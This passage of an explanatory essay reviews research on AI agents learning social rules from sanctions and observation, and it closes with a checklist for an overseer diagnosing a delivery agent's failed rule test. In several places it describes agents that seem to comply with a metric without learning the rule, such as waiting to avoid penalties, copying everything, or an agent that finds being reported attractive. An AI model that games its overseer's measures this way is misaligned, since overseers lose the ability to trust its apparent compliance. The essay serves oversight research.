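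If the overseer counted only crossings, a carrier that had learned to wait would seem to have learned the rule. If deliveries fall along with crossings, a larger penalty is likely to make the problem worse. The carrier needs a permitted route it can find easily, and the overseer could provide one by fencing both sides of the detour for the first few trips.

### Copying the rule along with everything else

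An agent that copies everyone around it will follow the community's rule without having identified it. To test for this, *NormGym* took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. Depending on the rule, they either always left through the same door or paused after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored perfectly on six of the eight rules.

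GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the two rules that forbade a door. In one case it took the pauses for queueing and right of way, and missed that the door was forbidden. Some decline was likely by chance alone, because the researchers had picked rules with perfect scores. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the model was not merely copying when it mastered a rule, but it provides no evidence about the many rules the model had not mastered.

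In the earlier debate experiment, from October 2026, Wynn and colleagues found far more copying. Their newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, discussed each of 50 difficult exam questions with two other agents over three rounds. The community had one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning. If not, they replied only "No response." This exclusion was the only sanction, and it didn't show which part of the message was wrong.

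A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions rarely followed the rule, even when the researchers replaced the small model with a leading one. Its instructions told it only to find ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage, and did not mention a rule. The researchers then added a step in which a model edited each message before the newcomer sent it, and conformity rose considerably.

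The version of this step that performed best on average told the editing model only to match the style of earlier conversations. It followed the rules about 61 per cent of the time without ever stating one. Versions that first worked out a description of the rule and then applied it did worse on average. An overseer that measured only conformity would therefore have preferred the version that did not try to find the rule.

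The difference became visible when the other agents also had harmless habits. In one community, the rule required the lightning bolt, while individual agents also habitually used a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". One editing model concluded that every message had to contain all four. In general, the models that most often followed the true rule also copied the most habits. Versions that compared answered messages with ignored ones copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied some.

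A newcomer that copies everything also never sees the evidence that would correct it, because a message with all four features gets an answer whichever of them the rule requires. If exactly one is necessary, the newcomer can find it with two messages. It includes two of the four features in the first message, and a reply or silence narrows the candidates to two. It includes only one of those in the second, and the result shows which one the rule requires.

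Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the editing models, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half, apparently because the habits used up the space. Preschool children did better in work by Keupp and colleagues, copying fewer pointless actions when copying meant a material loss. But a word limit is a weak way to teach an agent what not to copy, since nothing in the other agents' replies showed that the sonnet was unnecessary.

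The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly due to the timing of the sanctions. In the café, the red cross appeared at the step where an agent broke the rule, while exclusion came after an entire message. This is another reason to penalise the carrier at the moment it crosses. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much the timing contributed.

Compliance also varied between rules that differed only in an arbitrary word. One editing model, Qwen3 8B, began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required it, but used "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when the rule required that instead. An overseer should therefore try more than one version of an arbitrary marking, such as two colours of paint, before concluding that an agent cannot learn the rule.

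### Learning from what happens to others

Before language models became the usual test subjects, researchers designed agents to learn from the evidence that those models make little use of. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents zap one another with a beam and gave every agent a record of all the zaps. Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a small network that predicted from a single image whether the group would zap someone in that situation. Agents earned a bonus for zapping when their classifier predicted disapproval, and lost twice as much for zapping when it did not.

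In one game, the agents all gained if most berries were the same colour, but half of them preferred red and half green. In the other, there were two kinds of pollution, and the agents all had to clean up the same one. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, groups with classifiers coordinated better than groups without them. They also got more reward on average, even after subtracting what they lost through zaps.

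The researchers then varied the design in the pollution game. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the full record. When the classifiers never stopped learning, the group's earnings rose early but soon fell, possibly because a classifier gets no more examples of a behaviour that has died out and forgets how the group treats it. The researchers could not confirm this explanation, but they avoided the problem by freezing each classifier after 50 million steps.

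If that explanation is right, a carrier that keeps learning could lose the rule because it has obeyed for so long. The overseer could guard against this by repeating the tests on the trial strip every few months, with the penalty in place.

The experiment does not show that the agents had learned a rule in the sense tested here. Nobody moved them to a new place, and the classifiers relied on each agent's colour, which showed what kind of work it had last done. Some groups also settled on blue berries, which no member preferred, after early chance behaviour had favoured that colour. Carriers that penalised one another might likewise end up enforcing a rule the overseer never intended.

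Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, used no sanctions at all. Their learner watched three agents that already followed five rules about harvesting apples, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. It assumed that everyone shared the same rules, and it had a list of 68 possible ones. After each action it adjusted the probability of every rule on the list with Bayes' rule:

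P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule).

Suppose a new carrier initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a rule against crossing. It expects other carriers to go round 95 per cent of the time if there is a rule and half the time if there isn't. Each trip round that it sees multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The probability rises to about 57 per cent after five such trips and 97 per cent after ten. This carrier has learned from others' compliance alone, which the language models in the café hardly did.

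The method found most of the real rules but also many false ones. After watching for 300 steps, the learner had found 83 per cent of the rules in force, but only 32 per cent of its beliefs about the rules were correct, or four out of roughly 13. After 75 steps, it had found only 25 per cent of the rules, but 47 per cent of its beliefs were correct.

In many of its errors, the learner mistook circumstances for rules. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody moved about while it was very dirty, and the learner sometimes concluded that doing so was forbidden. The new carrier could make the same mistake. Its 50 per cent is only a guess about what others would do without a rule. If they go round because that path is smoother, it will still count every trip as evidence of a prohibition.

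The learner also made the opposite error, giving only a 40 per cent chance to a real rule that farmers had to pay their cleaners, probably because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaners. In a separate experiment, where new agents gradually replaced old ones, a limit on eating apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties to act did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each agent had fewer chances to see others perform them.

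Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions to this method, both as evidence that a rule exists and as a reason to follow it. This could correct both kinds of error. A single unpunished crossing would be strong evidence against a false prohibition, and a penalty when a cleaner goes unpaid would show that the duty was real.

### Practice on rules that serve no purpose

Researchers in this period also proposed that agents learn to deal with important rules by practising on pointless ones, which they call silly rules. In a 2019 simulation by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, groups with silly rules that placed little burden on them were better at keeping their members after a shock to confidence in enforcement. Silly rules gave members more chances to see whether the group still punished violations.

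*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on agents that had to learn everything from experience, including how to see and move. Groups of eight looked for berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the value of later berries fell from 4 points to 1. Some populations had no rule, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the rest had a taboo on both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry.

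When an agent broke a taboo, the other agents saw it change colour. Any agent that then hit it with a beam gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20 points. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison because the harm came too long after they ate it. The taboo replaced that delayed harm with a quick penalty.

Adding the silly rule helped further. Populations with both taboos spent less time poisoned, and later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Unlike some populations with a single taboo, they did not relapse into punishing innocent agents. The silly rule probably helped because it led to more violations early in training, which gave the agents more opportunities to learn how punishment works.

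The group as a whole benefited only temporarily. Every successful punishment, including those for eating a harmless berry, reduced the group's total score by 20 points. The populations with a silly rule earned clearly more only in the middle stages of learning, the third and fourth of ten periods. Their advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

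These agents had to learn both to punish and to obey, but an overseer that does all the punishing itself only needs the carrier to learn to obey. The overseer could still give the carrier a harmless practice rule, such as keeping off a painted square with nothing under it, and see whether the carrier then learns the next rule faster.

Recent evidence for that kind of transfer is weak. *NormGym* trained a small language model on 33 of its rules and tested it on the other 17. Before training, the model had no joint successes in 51 episodes. After practising both choosing permitted moves and judging other agents' moves, it had seven. Its accuracy on the exercises improved far more. For example, when it practised only judging, its accuracy at telling whether another agent's move broke an unfamiliar rule rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but it still had no joint successes.

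Even after training, the model hardly changed its guesses when it watched others. The practice rules also resembled the test rules, because both were of the same type. A larger model or a different kind of training might do better, but an overseer should not assume that practice on one rule will prepare an agent for a very different one.

### What the learners knew at the start

All these learners began with help that an agent of unknown design might not have.

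| Learner | What the designers supplied | What it had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in *NormGym* | Language, a map with named objects, the points, the meaning of the red cross, and the hint that a rule might apply | What the rule was |
| Newcomers in the study by Wynn and colleagues | Language and a reason to keep others talking | What the rule was and, in the simplest version, that there was one |
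| Agents of Vinitsky and colleagues | A record of all sanctions, colours that showed each agent's last work, and a motive to punish with the group | How to play, and what the group punished |
| Learner of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | A model of the world, 68 candidate rules and a motive to comply | Which of the 68 applied |
| Agents of Köster and colleagues | Marks on offenders and points for punishing them | How to see, move, forage, punish and avoid taboo berries |

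The language models shared a language and most of a world model with the experimenters, and the points gave them a known goal, so they lacked only the content of the rule. An agent without that help would probably do worse with the same 200 steps, because it would first have to discover that the red cross was connected to its own moves.

Agents that know very little can still learn to avoid penalised acts, as the berry-eaters did, but they need much more experience. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that earlier trial-and-error methods required. Much of the difference came from the list of 68 rules, which included the right ones. If an agent has no category that matches the strip, the true rule is not on its list, and no evidence can make that rule more probable. The agent will settle on a substitute, such as avoiding coarse gravel.

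The overseer can expose such substitutes by varying everything about the strip except what the rule depends on. If the agent trained on one strip with gravel and another without it, "avoid gravel" would not account for all the penalties. An agent that still failed on a third strip might lack the category the rule depends on, and more penalties would not supply it.

### Reading a failed test

When the carrier fails a test, the overseer can work through these checks in order, because the early ones take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary.

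1. Check that the carrier could have passed. Lead it along the permitted route between temporary fences. If it cannot complete the trip even then, the test says nothing about the rule.
2. Check the sensor and the record of penalties. If some crossings brought no penalty, or some trips round did, the carrier may have learned accurately from bad evidence.
3. Look at deliveries. If they have fallen along with crossings, the carrier may have learned to wait. Make the permitted route easier to find before changing the penalty.
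4. Return to the original strip. If the carrier now crosses there too, remove the attraction for a few trips to see whether it has forgotten the rule or finds the penalty worth paying. A carrier like Anchor in CoordX World, whose goal made being reported attractive, needs a different penalty or a fence.
5. If it fails only on a new strip, copy the features of the old one to the new one, one at a time. The feature that makes it turn back is probably part of the rule it has learned.
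6. If it avoids ground that nobody marked, give it a reason to go there and leave those trips unpenalised. If it still keeps away, guide it across once, since it cannot discover that the ground is permitted without entering it.
7. If its behaviour changed when the other carriers took up a new habit, test it alone. A carrier that obeys only in company has probably been copying.
8. If it failed only after the penalties stopped, restore them and see how many it needs before it stays off again. One or two would suggest that it still knew the rule and had kept it only because of the penalties.
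9. If none of these checks explains the failure, keep the real strip fenced and treat the carrier as one that has not learned the rule.
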